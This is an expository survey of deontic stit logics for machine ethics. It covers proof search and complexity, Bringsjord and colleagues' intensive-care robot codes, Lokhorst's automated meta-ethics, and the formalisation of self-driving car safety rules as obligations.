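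Van Berkel and Lyon consider two agents who each have two options and a duty they could break, and find only three possible patterns. Further breakable duties can arise only if both agents keep their duty, only if both break it, or only if exactly one keeps it. A logic for a hospital must allow further duties in all of these cases. Allowing more utility values solves the problem. For instance, if histories where the robot waits have utilities from 0 to 4 and those where it delivers have utilities from 5 to 9, later duties can arise whichever it does. Van Berkel and Lyon's construction avoids the problem by letting a history's utility change from moment to moment. They left the design of suitable long-term utilities to later work.

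### A search that ends in a proof or a countermodel

The axioms are hard for a program to use because proving B by the first rule requires finding some A for which it can prove both A and A → B, and there are infinitely many candidates for A. Lyon and van Berkel (2024) instead use a sequent calculus in which every formula in a proof is part of the formula to be proved. Each line has the form "facts ⇒ claims" and means that if all the facts hold, at least one claim is true. The facts concern which worlds are ideal and which belong to the same action, and each claim is a formula at a named world.

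The procedure takes any formula, assumes it is false at some world x, and works out what else must then be true. If a formula of the form "A and B" must be false, the search splits into two branches, because either part could be the false one. A branch closes if a formula and its negation would both have to be false at the same world. An optional rule limits an agent to k actions. For a robot with three actions, the rule takes any four worlds and splits the search into six branches, one for each pair of worlds that might belong to the same action.

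For example, "if the robot ought to leave the dock, it can" is written ⊙r d → ◇[r]d. The procedure first moves negations inward, which turns the formula into P¬d ∨ ◇[r]d, where PA means that A is true at one or more of the robot's ideal worlds. In the search below, Iz means that world z is ideal for the robot, and Rzu means that worlds z and u belong to the same action.

```
1.                 ⇒  x: P¬d ∨ ◇[r]d
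2.                 ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: ◇[r]d
3.  Iz             ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: ◇[r]d
4.  Iz             ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: ◇[r]d,  z: [r]d
5.  Iz, Rzu        ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: ◇[r]d,  u: d
6.  Iz, Rzu, Iu    ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: ◇[r]d,  u: d
7.  Iz, Rzu, Iu    ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: ◇[r]d,  u: d,  u: ¬d
```

Line 2 splits the "or" into two claims that must both be false. Line 3 introduces an ideal world z, since every agent has one. If ◇[r]d is false, [r]d is false everywhere, including at z (line 4), so d is false at some world u in the same action as z (line 5). If one world in an action is ideal, all of them are, so u is ideal too (line 6). If P¬d is false, ¬d is false at every ideal world, including u (line 7). But d and ¬d can't both be false at u, so the only branch closes, and the seven lines form a proof when read from bottom to top.

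Now take the invalid formula ⊙r d → d, "if the robot ought to leave, it leaves":

```
1.        ⇒  x: P¬d ∨ d
2.        ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: d
3.  Iz    ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: d
4.  Iz    ⇒  x: P¬d,  x: d,  z: ¬d
```

This time the claims that have to be false can all be false together. Making d false at x and true at z gives a countermodel with two worlds, each in a different action. At x the robot stays, although its only ideal action is to leave. This countermodel adds an agent to the two-world ward that refuted Op → p in SDL.

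A naive program, however, would not stop at line 4. The rule that introduced z can introduce a second ideal world, which receives the same claim ¬d, then a third, and so on forever. Van Berkel and Lyon met such an endless search in their 2020 paper and had to inspect the rules to see that it could never succeed. The 2024 procedure has a loop check that detects this repetition and ends the search. Lyon and van Berkel argue that earlier procedures for stit logics without such a check may fail to terminate. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) explains that the search looks for a proof and builds a countermodel at the same time, so it needs no separate program to find countermodels.

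Lyon and van Berkel use the procedure to check, from a knowledge base of facts and obligations, whether an agent has a certain duty, whether a choice it is considering complies with its duties, and whether it can still fulfil all its duties together. The last check would catch the code that sends the robot to two wards at noon. If a duty does not follow from the knowledge base, the countermodel describes a situation where all the premises hold and the duty does not, which a designer can read to find the missing rule. The earlier implementation of Horty's logic in the proof system Athena could check proofs but had no search procedure guaranteed to stop.

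### How long an answer can take

Decidability guarantees only that a procedure will eventually give an answer. Complexity results describe how the required computation grows with the length of the formula in the worst case. They usually concern satisfiability, meaning whether a formula is true at some point in some model. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a procedure that decides satisfiability can also decide validity.

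Balbiani and colleagues determined the complexity of satisfiability for stit logic without time or obligations. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. A satisfiable formula then has a model whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length, and a program can check a proposed model quickly. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The method behind this bound considers models with up to 2ⁿ worlds for a formula of n symbols, which is about a billion worlds for n = 30. No algorithm can solve this problem quickly on every input, whether or not P equals NP. Both results hold for cstit and dstit.

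Adding obligations can't make the decision problem easier. Any stit model becomes a neutral deontic model if one marks every world as ideal for every agent, so a program that decides the deontic logic also decides the logic without obligations. Treating a wet floor as an agent makes the problem harder for a robot alone in a corridor, because it raises the number of agents from one to two and so moves the problem into the higher complexity class.

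The formulas so far concern what each agent does separately. A group sees to it that A if its members' actions together guarantee A. With three or more agents, a logic that can express this for every group is undecidable, a result usually credited to Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber (2008). One can see why by picturing the worlds as points in a cube, where each of three agents chooses one coordinate. Two agents acting together fix two coordinates and leave the third open, so the three pairs let a formula quantify over all values along each axis separately. Balbiani and colleagues note that Roger Maddux had proved the logic of three such independent axes undecidable. Without groups, the logic is decidable for any number of agents.

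A designer can avoid the problem by allowing only nested groups, such as the robot, the robot with its nurse, and the whole ward staff. This restriction excludes any formula about both the robot with the nurse and the robot with the doctor. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) translates stit into a related logic and shows that the corresponding nested fragment is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula.

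Much less is known about logics with time. In 2019, Van Berkel and Lyon left open whether their logic is decidable. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) proves decidability for a logic in which time advances in steps. Its method searches models with up to about 2^(2ⁿ) states, a number with 309 digits when n = 10. The paper describes this bound as very rough, so the computation actually needed may be much less.

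These are worst cases, and real codes may be much easier. But a robot in operation can't rely on that, and Lyon and van Berkel say that logical methods may not be the best choice when decisions have to be fast. Their procedure seems better suited to the design stage, when a search can run overnight and someone has time to study the countermodel. SPINdle, whose language is much less expressive, answered within milliseconds in the Pac-Man experiments.

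On the ward, the robot can compute its optimal actions from the table without proofs. It has three actions, so there are three pairs to compare in each background state. If the nurse is the only other agent, that makes six comparisons. With ten other agents who have two options each, there are 3,072, which is still trivial. With thirty, there are about 3.2 billion, and the designer has to leave some agents out of the model or specify what the robot does until it has an answer.

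## Proving a hospital robot's actions permissible

Bringsjord and colleagues applied Horty's logic to hospital robots but left out its utilities. They used Murakami's axioms and had people enter the robots' duties as premises, so the robots never compare actions in a table. A robot may perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible under a code its human overseers selected.

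### From a code to a proof

The overseers first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues do not favor any ethical theory and would let a hospital mix them, for instance by using utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and duty-based rules for mercy killing. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation ...*, call such mixtures flawed because the theories are incompatible. A dose that relieves pain but may shorten life falls under both sets of rules. If one set requires the dose and the other forbids it, the premises contradict each other in Horty's logic, and the hospital needs another rule to decide which set has priority.

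Someone then translates the code into formulas, using terms such as "patient", "medication" and "surgical procedure", and adds general truths and facts about the building. A realistic code would have to classify everything the robots can do as permissible, forbidden or obligatory.

Programmers also encode the logic's rules of proof but not its semantics, so the program can derive one formula from another but contains no moments, histories or values. Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption, derives something from it and then discharges it, as mathematicians do. The overseers are supposed to be able to follow the robot's reasons, and few people can read proofs by resolution, the method many automatic provers use.

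If the prover returns no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while a team of people works out the answer with an interactive reasoning system. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, explained that people have to help because machines are "such dim reasoners". But suspension can also do harm, such as leaving a patient in pain while the robot asks whether it may give a painkiller.

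### Horty's logic as a program

In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a natural-deduction version of Horty's logic in Athena, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Ordinary first-order logic has no operator for "ought", and its predicates apply to things rather than to formulas. The remedy is to treat each deontic formula as a thing, built up by functions in the way that 2 + 3 is built from 2 and 3. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a simple version that readers can try in any first-order prover. Here `n` stands for "not", `o` for "ought to see to it that", and the predicate `T` marks theorems:

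```
¬term                              n(term)
⊙R1 ¬term                          o(r1, n(term))
"⊙R1 ¬term is a theorem"           T(o(r1, n(term)))
```

The rules of proof become functions that take established formulas and return a new one. A function for "ought implies can", for example, would accept ⊙r A, return ◇[r]A, and fail on input of any other form. A proof is then a program that calls such functions, and running it yields either the theorem or an error. The example below follows the style of NDL, a related proof language that Arkoudas designed. It shows that if a robot ends life support only with authorisation, then without authorisation it does not end it:

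```
assume ends ==> authorised
  assume ~authorised
    suppose-absurd ends
      modus-ponens (ends ==> authorised), ends    -- authorised
      absurd authorised, ~authorised              -- contradiction
Result: (ends ==> authorised) ==> (~authorised ==> ~ends)
```

Each indented part holds only under the assumption above it. By one of Murakami's rules, if A is a theorem, so is □A. A function that applied this rule to a temporary assumption could wrongly go from "suppose R1 ends the life support" to "it is settled that R1 ends it", and then to "R1 ought to end it". Using `T` to enter ordinary facts about the ward risks the same mistake, since those facts are not theorems.

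A successful run establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises by the encoded rules, but a failed run shows only that this particular proof does not work. Lyon and van Berkel note that the 2005 work did not ensure that the program terminates correctly, construct explicit proofs automatically, or explain why a search has failed. Their own procedure does all three for the same logic. Murakami had already proved the logic decidable, so for a small code a program could have replaced the human helpers, but nobody had yet written one.

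### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues work through an example set in 2020, in a hospital where teams of robots deliver much of the care. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but recovering. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very expensive drug for extreme pain. Each robot could do one harmful thing. R1 could end H1's life support without human authorisation (*term*) to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay H2's drug (*delay*) to save the hospital money.

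There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J\* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and covers only R2, while O\* extends it to R1.

```
J   →  ⊙R1 term
J*  →  J  ∧  ⊙R2 delay
O   →  ⊙R2 ¬delay
O*  →  O  ∧  ⊙R1 ¬term
```

Bringsjord and colleagues gave the four outcomes labels instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that people must evaluate outcomes by their utility. From best to worst, the labels are +!!, −, −! and −!!.

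| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 maintains life support | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

The overseers suppose each code in turn and ask whether the best outcome follows. The answer is yes only for O\*:

```
1. O*                          supposition
2. ⊙R1 ¬term                   from O*
3. ⊙R2 ¬delay                  from O*, which includes O
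4. [R1]¬term  ∧  [R2]¬delay    the robots meet their obligations
5. +!!                         from the table
```

None of the other three codes guarantees the best outcome. Under J\*, the robots produce the worst outcome. Under J, R1 ends the life support, and the result is −! or −!!, depending on R2. Under O, H2 gets the drug, but no rule covers R1, so the best outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result can be obtained only if O\* is in force. This is too strong, since R1 might leave the life support on without being told to. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) makes the more careful claim that J, J\* and O are not sufficient to guarantee the best outcome.

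That paper recast the example in SDL, and *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) also used SDL, with a first-order prover called Hyper. SDL doesn't represent agents, but the example loses little, because the proof for O\* depends almost entirely on line 4 and never compares actions or relies on the agents' independence.

### Robots that do whatever they ought

Line 4 rests on the assumption that the robots meet all their stringent obligations, which Bringsjord and colleagues call a "natural and key assumption". A robot's obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that obligation. They explain that you may simply be obliged to arrive on time for a meeting, but your obligation is more severe if you are obliged to have it. In symbols, the assumption is ⊙r ⊙r A → [r]A.

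This seems to single out a few especially serious duties. In Horty's semantics, however, a robot has the same duties in every history through the moment, and it follows that all of them are stringent:

```
1. ⊙r A         the robot ought to see to it that A
2. ◇⊙r A        whatever is true is possible
3. □⊙r A        by the axiom ◇⊙r A → □⊙r A
4. ⊙r ⊙r A      whatever is settled is obligatory
5. [r]A         by the assumption
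```

So the assumption is effectively that the robots do whatever they ought to do. The converse of the step from line 1 to line 4 also holds. If ⊙r ⊙r A is true, then ⊙r A is possible by "ought implies can", and therefore settled by the axiom in line 3. The logic allows no distinction between stringent and ordinary obligations.

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that overseers could use an interactive system to prove the assumption, which they compare to the theorem ◇□P → □P of ordinary modal logic. The axiom in line 3 has a similar form, but it concerns which duties a robot has, not whether the robot fulfils them. The assumption is not provable, because it fails in the two-world countermodel to ⊙r d → d. In that model, every obligation is stringent, and the robot stays at the dock although it ought to leave.

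The proof therefore guarantees only that the best outcome results if O\* is in force, the robots do what O\* requires, and the outcomes have the right labels. It checks the code by exposing the missing rule in O, and finding such a gap in a code of several hundred rules would be valuable. But the project set out to ensure that robots behave correctly, and the proof takes their correct behaviour as a premise, so engineers have to ensure it by other means. If a fault causes R1 to break a rule and someone enters this fact, the premises contradict each other, and the prover can then derive permission to end the life support.

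The meaning of *term* causes another difficulty. Bringsjord and colleagues paraphrase the extra rule in O\* as "H1's life is sustained". No robot can guarantee that a trauma patient survives, so on this reading "ought implies can" rules out O\*. If ¬term means only that R1 does not switch off the machine, R1 can guarantee it, but the best outcome is then compatible with H1 dying of her injuries or a visitor unplugging the machine.

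### Organs for five patients

J is called utilitarian, but nobody derived it from utilities; it is a premise of the proof, like the other three codes. Horty's definitions require only the order of the outcomes, so they apply directly to the table. For R1, maintaining life support is better than ending it whether R2 gives the drug on time (+!! against −!) or delays it (− against −!!), so maintaining life support dominates. For R2, giving the drug on time dominates delaying it in the same way. The dominance ought thus gives the robots exactly the two duties in O\*, and a utilitarian who accepted this ranking would have to reject J.

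The duty in J requires a different ranking. Suppose the value of a history is the number of survivors among H1 and the five people who need organs. Ending life support then scores 5 and maintaining it scores 1, whatever R2 does, so R1 ought to kill H1. This is the organ-transplant objection to act utilitarianism, which seems to require killing one patient whenever the organs would save several others. Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to follow codes from human overseers partly to rule out such killings.

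An act utilitarian can reply that the count of survivors leaves out most of the consequences. If people learned that hospitals kill patients for organs, many would stay away and some would die. That is probably true, but it makes H1's safety depend on a forecast, and a robot confident of secrecy would lose this reason to spare her. Rule utilitarians instead ask which rules would have the best consequences if people generally followed them, and a rule against harvesting organs from living patients does well on this test. Bringsjord and colleagues note that philosophers introduced rule utilitarianism to deal with cases like this. Their own way of selecting O\* resembles it. The overseers compare codes by the outcomes they guarantee, and the robots must then follow the selected code even when breaking it would save more lives.

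Horty's refusal to use probabilities gives H1 little protection. Suppose the transplant surgeons may refuse to use the organs, in which case ending the life support saves nobody:

| Number of survivors | Surgeons use the organs | Surgeons refuse |
|---|---|---|
| R1 maintains life support | 1 | 1 |
| R1 ends life support | 5 | 0 |

Neither action dominates the other, so R1 no longer has a duty to kill H1. But it also has no duty to spare her, so ending the life support is permitted, and a robot restricted to permissible actions could still do it.

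One solution is to test an action for more than its total value. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines several principles for judging a robot's plan. The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in. The do-no-harm principle permits a plan only if it does not cause anything bad. If the surgeons are certain to use the organs and only survivors count, killing H1 passes the utilitarian test and fails the do-no-harm test. These verdicts are computed from the outcomes, whereas J stipulates its verdict, but people still have to specify which facts are bad. Bringsjord's group later combined utilities with prohibitions in a richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus.

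### Lies, speed and unclear codes

Bringsjord and colleagues name three threats to their method, beginning with people who fail in their duties. Logics that avoid Chisholm's paradox help a robot that knows a duty has been violated. Briggs points out in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that a robot may not know this, and that even a perfect ethical reasoner goes wrong if its input is false.

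The robot in his thought experiment has one ethical rule, which is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower, but when told to go straight ahead it drives into the tower, because nobody gave it the rule that driving into a tower knocks it down. After the programmers fix this, the operator claims the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A later version trusts its sensors, so the operator says the owner has given him the tower. The programmers then make the robot disbelieve anyone who has ordered something unethical. This makes it useless to people who merely confused two towers, since they can no longer explain their mistake.

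The intensive-care robots are vulnerable to the same trick. *Term* means ending life support *without human authorisation*, so the rule would not cover ending it on a forged authorisation. H1 would die even though the proof for O\* would still be valid. Briggs suggests that the robot could ask whether the operator knows the rule, understands what the order will do and still wants it done, though he admits that judging the answers raises the same problem. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider a related case, in which an artificial agent has to solve an ethical problem using what other agents have told it, possibly at second hand.

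The second threat is that proofs may be too slow. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot to need at most four million formulas, counting the code, the general truths and the local facts, and thought that the provers of 2006 could already handle sets of that size fast enough. The number of formulas is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because their content also matters, and realistic codes need a richer language than the intensive-care example. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) found that the undecidability of higher-order logic often does not prevent efficient experiments, but their evidence comes from case studies in which people test theories, where a slow answer does less harm than at a patient's bedside.

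Expressing even Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans or, through inaction, to let them come to harm, requires the richer language. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch the law as a formula about all robots, humans and states of affairs. If a state of affairs would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that the state does not obtain. Combined with "ought implies can", this means that each robot can prevent every possible injury on its own. If even one robot cannot prevent some injury, the premises become inconsistent.

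The third threat is that people may be unable to state a code. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method cannot help in that case, and they recommend that engineers build no robots for life-or-death situations where experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English. Dyoub and Lisi try to relax this requirement with fuzzy rules, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a kind of graph, to check for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. Fuzzy rules help with vague terms, but human experts still write them, and a harmful rule can pass all four checks.

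*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a robot that keeps humans out of harm's way when it can, and a model checker can verify parts of the system. But the language also requires people to decide the ethical priorities beforehand.

### Machines that examine their own moral logic

The overseers choose the logic as well as the code. In 2011 Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed that robots could take over part of this work. He called the field computational meta-ethics, or automated reasoning about automated moral reasoning. His example robot combines the deontic principles of Ernst Mally's 1926 system with one of seven logics, which differ mainly in the meaning of "if … then". A monitoring module tests each combination by running a theorem prover and countermodel finders in parallel on the four formulas below. It accepts a logic only if the first three are refutable and the fourth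 is provable.

| Logic | A → OA | OA → A | O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) | OA → ¬O¬A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak strict implication | provable | provable | provable | provable |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | provable | provable | provable | provable |
| Intuitionistic logic | provable | refuted | refuted | provable |
| R | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| RM | refuted | refuted | provable | refuted |
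| RM3 | refuted | provable | provable | provable |
| KR | refuted | refuted | refuted | provable |

Only KR passes. It is one of the table's four relevance logics, which are designed to require the "if" part of a conditional to be relevant to the "then" part. Most of the tests were easy, but for Łukasiewicz's logic the prover took several hours to find two proofs of about a hundred lines each. The tests on these four formulas all finished, but R and KR are undecidable, so other tests on them could in principle run forever, which Lokhorst says would be fatal for a robot in a hospital.

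The choice of KR depends heavily on the criteria, which the designer fixes in advance. In KR, as in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. None of the four formulas tests for this, although it makes Chisholm's paradox so dangerous for a robot. R does not have this defect and fails only because it allows conflicting obligations. R is also the only one of the seven that does not let one derive an obligation from plain facts, but Lokhorst doubts that a computer would be clever enough to discover this.

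Provers have since helped researchers examine ethical arguments as well as logics. Parent and Benzmüller used them to study the repugnant conclusion, and *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that provers helped uncover hidden issues in an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. People still decided which argument to test and what to do about the problems.

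A monitor with Lokhorst's criteria would also have detected the assumption in the intensive-care example. With the assumption added, ⊙r A implies [r]A, which implies A, and the implication from ⊙r A to A is the second formula on his list of undesirable theorems. The monitor would not have detected J, because the four formulas are about the general behavior of "ought" and none of them is about killing a patient.

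## Checking the obligations of a self-driving car model

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a model of a car in which every possible future has a value, and a program computes whether the car has a given duty. In the intensive-care example, by contrast, people typed in every duty as a premise. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep the utilities in Horty's logic, which they call dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), and use the logic as a specification language, in which engineers state what a system should do before they build it. Their 2020 paper sets out the method, and a longer 2021 version adds a working program and a case study.

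Engineers usually write specifications in temporal logic. It can express that a car will eventually change lanes, but not whether the car causes the change or just slides on a wet patch, nor whether it ought to change lanes. Horty's logic can express agency and obligation but has few operators for time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore place formulas of CTL\*, a temporal logic common in model checking, inside Horty's operators. The formulas below use the words "next", "always" (from now on) and "eventually" for the CTL\* operators.

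### Driving rules as obligations

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a minimum standard that every self-driving car should satisfy. They worked at Mobileye, which Intel owned when Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took up the proposal. If all cars followed RSS, there would supposedly be no accidents. Its equations of motion determine, for instance, the minimum safe distance between two cars. In words, the rules are roughly these:

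1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Let others give you the right-of-way, and do not take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. When changing lanes, you need not wait forever for a perfect gap.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise rules 1, 2, 3 and 6, and set rules 4 and 5 aside as too vague. They leave out the equations because they model the planner that decides to change lanes, not the controller that steers.

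The formal version of Rule 2 requires that, at all times, if there is a cut-in, it is not reckless. This is logically the same as requiring that there is never a reckless cut-in. The formula leaves the difficult part of the rule, the word "reckless", undefined and treats it as a basic statement.

### A duty to refrain from collisions

The obvious way to write rule 1 is that the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead. The alternative uses dstit, the operator that requires the outcome to have been avoidable:

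```
Plain duty:         ⊙[car cstit: ¬hit]
Duty to refrain:    ⊙[car cstit: ¬[car dstit: hit]]
```

Suppose a collision has become inevitable on an icy road. No action guarantees ¬hit, so the plain duty is false by "ought implies can". The 2020 paper is therefore mistaken when it argues against the plain duty because it would stay in force even though no controller could meet it. The 2021 version counts the duty's being false in this case as an advantage. The duty to refrain remains true, but only trivially, because no agent deliberately brings about a collision that is already inevitable.

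The 2021 version has a better argument for using the duty to refrain. Over a long drive, hardly any single action guarantees that the car will hit nobody, because the outcome also depends on later choices by the car and other drivers. The plain duty would then be false at almost every moment, so the car would have no duty about rear-end collisions. The duty to refrain is true whenever no optimal action makes an avoidable collision certain, and an ordinary car in ordinary traffic can meet that condition.

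However, this duty is very weak. Suppose a car follows one metre behind a truck on the motorway. Whether it hits the truck depends on whether the truck brakes, so the car does not see to it that they collide. Once the truck brakes, the collision is inevitable, so the car does not deliberately see to it then either. The car hits the truck without ever violating its duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rely on the lower-level controller to prevent this. The RSS equations would forbid driving so close, and a formal rule about keeping the safe distance would be nearer to the original proposal than either formula.

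Letting impossible duties lapse also causes a problem. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, returns to the holiday cottage that must have no fence or, if it has one, a white fence. DAU can represent an owner who chooses to put up a fence and then ought to have a white one. But if it is settled that there is a fence, the rule against fences contradicts the facts, and any conclusion follows. People can still reason about a rule that can no longer be followed, and would paint the fence white.

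### Making other cars yield

A car takes the right-of-way if it proceeds although some other car has not yielded. The first version of rule 3 forbids this, which means that the car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone else yields:

```
⊙[car cstit: ¬proceeds ∨ everyone_yields]
```

Now suppose the car skids on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding. If every optimal action guarantees "A or B", and A is false in every possible history, then every optimal action guarantees B. The skidding car therefore ought to see to it that everyone else yields. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find this unreasonable, because the car does not control the others, and replace the formula with

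```
⊙[car cstit: always (¬granted → ¬proceeds)]
```

The same argument applies to this rule, although it is meant to be more passive, because "if not granted, then it does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "it does not proceed, or the right-of-way is granted". The skidding car therefore ought to see to it that it is granted the right-of-way. The new formula still refers implicitly to the other drivers, since they are the ones who grant it.

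The bad duty can arise only in a model where the car can force the other cars to stop. If they decide for themselves whether to yield, the car cannot guarantee that they will, so both versions of the rule become false during the skid. But if an engineer gives a theorem prover the rule as a fixed premise, the skid produces a contradiction. A conditional obligation not to proceed, given that the right-of-way is not granted, seems safer. This is also false during a skid, and it never requires anything of the other cars.

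Rule 3 also needs a positive requirement, since traffic would stand still if no car ever received the right-of-way. For Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, the cars as a group ought to see to it that some car is granted the right-of-way. They leave the question of what each car must do as its share for later.

The treatment of rule 6 changed between the two papers. In 2020, a car that wanted to change lanes had an obligation not to deliberately wait for the right-of-way, so it could be at fault for waiting. The 2020 paper claims that a model can have this obligation together with rule 3 if, among other things, every optimal action contains a history in which the car proceeds without the right-of-way. The idea is that the car will avoid this history later. But the dominance ought requires A to be true in every history that an optimal action leaves open, including those the car would never choose later.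 A single history in which the car proceeds without the right-of-way therefore makes rule 3 false.

The 2021 paper recasts rule 6 as a permission. It defines permission in the usual way, as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so a car has permission to see to A if at least one of its optimal actions leaves A possible. The paper's paraphrase, that the car can ensure A without violating any obligation, is stronger than this definition.

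### A new duty after a wrong lane change

The 2020 paper uses a lane change to show what values add to temporal logic. A car is behind a slower one and can stay there or pull out into the opposite lane. If it pulls out, it can then return or stay in the path of oncoming traffic. With illustrative numbers, the histories have these values:

| What the car does | Value |
|---|---|
| Stays behind the slower car | 9 |
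| Pulls out and returns within two steps | 5 |
| Pulls out and stays in the opposite lane | 0 |

At first the car ought to see to it that it does not change lanes. If it pulls out anyway, only the histories worth 5 and 0 remain, and it now ought to return within two steps. Nobody wrote a rule for this case, whereas in temporal logic alone a designer would have had to add one, such as "if there is oncoming traffic, change lanes".

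The designer still had to think about oncoming traffic to assign the 0. A single ranking has the advantage of yielding duties at every moment, including moments nobody considered, but a bad ranking yields bad duties in the same way. As with the robot that delivers late, the car would have no further duty if every history after its first mistake had the same value. Side effects also become duties here, so if the best histories all keep the motor's energy consumption within some limit, the car ought to keep it within that limit.

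Duties do not always carry over from one moment to the next. If a car ought to see to it that A is true at the next moment, it may no longer have that obligation once the moment arrives. The 2021 version gives a counterexample in which the agent has not acted optimally in the meantime, so A may be false in the best of the remaining histories. If the agent does act optimally, the duty carries over, but only trivially. The action already guaranteed A, so A is settled at the next moment, and everything settled is obligatory.

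In this logic, a duty is something that a single present action guarantees, whatever the agent does afterwards. Driving to an exit takes a series of actions, and the first usually doesn't guarantee that the car will reach it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) turned to strategic obligations, which concern an agent's whole course of action.

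### Accidents between other cars

Under RSS, a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car can also contribute to accidents between others. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind it to brake and be hit by a third car. They claim to show with Horty's logic that RSS allows a car to do this.

Let "crash" mean that two other cars collide, and suppose that the car facilitates the crash if [car dstit: crash] is true. The car refrains from facilitating it if it deliberately sees to it that this formula is false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the car to refrain from refraining, and they cite a theorem of Horty's:

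```
[car dstit: ¬[car dstit: ¬[car dstit: crash]]]  ≡  [car dstit: crash]
```

The theorem is correct. If some of the car's actions guarantee the crash and others do not, refraining means taking one of the others. Refraining from refraining then means taking an action that guarantees the crash. If no action guarantees an avoidable crash, both sides of the equivalence are false.

But RSS only declines to give the car a duty to refrain, which is a different matter. Refraining from refraining is something that a car does. The absence of a duty is compatible with any behaviour, and a car without a duty to refrain may still refrain on every journey. The absence of the duty is written

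```
¬⊙[car cstit: ¬[car dstit: crash]]
```

By the definition of permission, this formula is already a permission to facilitate the crash. If RSS really denies that there is a duty not to facilitate it, the conclusion that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want follows in one step, without Horty's theorem. If RSS is merely silent, the conclusion does not follow, just as the lack of a rule about windows in a hospital code does not prove that a robot may open one.

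Other rules may fill this gap. Rule 5 requires a car to avoid accidents where it can, and its wording doesn't limit this to accidents involving the car itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set this rule aside. In their second example, a car suddenly crosses two lanes and startles another driver into a collision. Crossing the lanes this way may well be a reckless cut-in under rule 2.

Adding the missing duty in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's notation would not solve the problem they describe. The driver behind could have kept a greater distance, so braking does not guarantee the crash, and in stit logic the braking car does not see to it that the crash happens. The car could go on braking and still fulfil its duty to refrain. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that facilitating a crash amounts to seeing to it. Their complaint about RSS seems reasonable, but facilitating an accident usually means making it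 more likely, which Horty's logic cannot express.

### How the program finds an obligation

To check obligations automatically, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the car by what they call a stit automaton. It has finitely many states, and each state has a list of the basic statements that are true there. In each state the car can take certain actions, and an action may lead to several different states, because other things on the road also affect the outcome. Each transition has a weight. Following transitions forever produces a history, and an accumulation function turns its weights w₀, w₁, w₂ … into a single value:

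- the minimum of all the weights
- the discounted sum w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1
- the long-run average.

If each weight is the time left before a possible collision, for example, the minimum is the shortest such time in the history, and the best history is the one with the largest minimum. A plain sum would not work because, with positive weights, it could be infinite for every history, which would make every history ideal.

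To check whether the car ought to see to A, the program goes through four steps:

1. For each action available at the start, it builds a copy of the automaton in which every run begins with that action and then continues freely.
2. It computes the best and the worst value of any run in each copy.
3. It discards an action if its best value is below the worst value of some other action.
4. It passes the remaining copies to an ordinary temporal model checker. If A is true in every run of every remaining copy, the car has the obligation.

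For a duty to refrain, the last step must also determine whether the outcome was avoidable. With a discounted sum, the program finds the extreme values by treating the automaton as a Markov decision process and solving it with value iteration, a standard algorithm that improves its estimates step by step.

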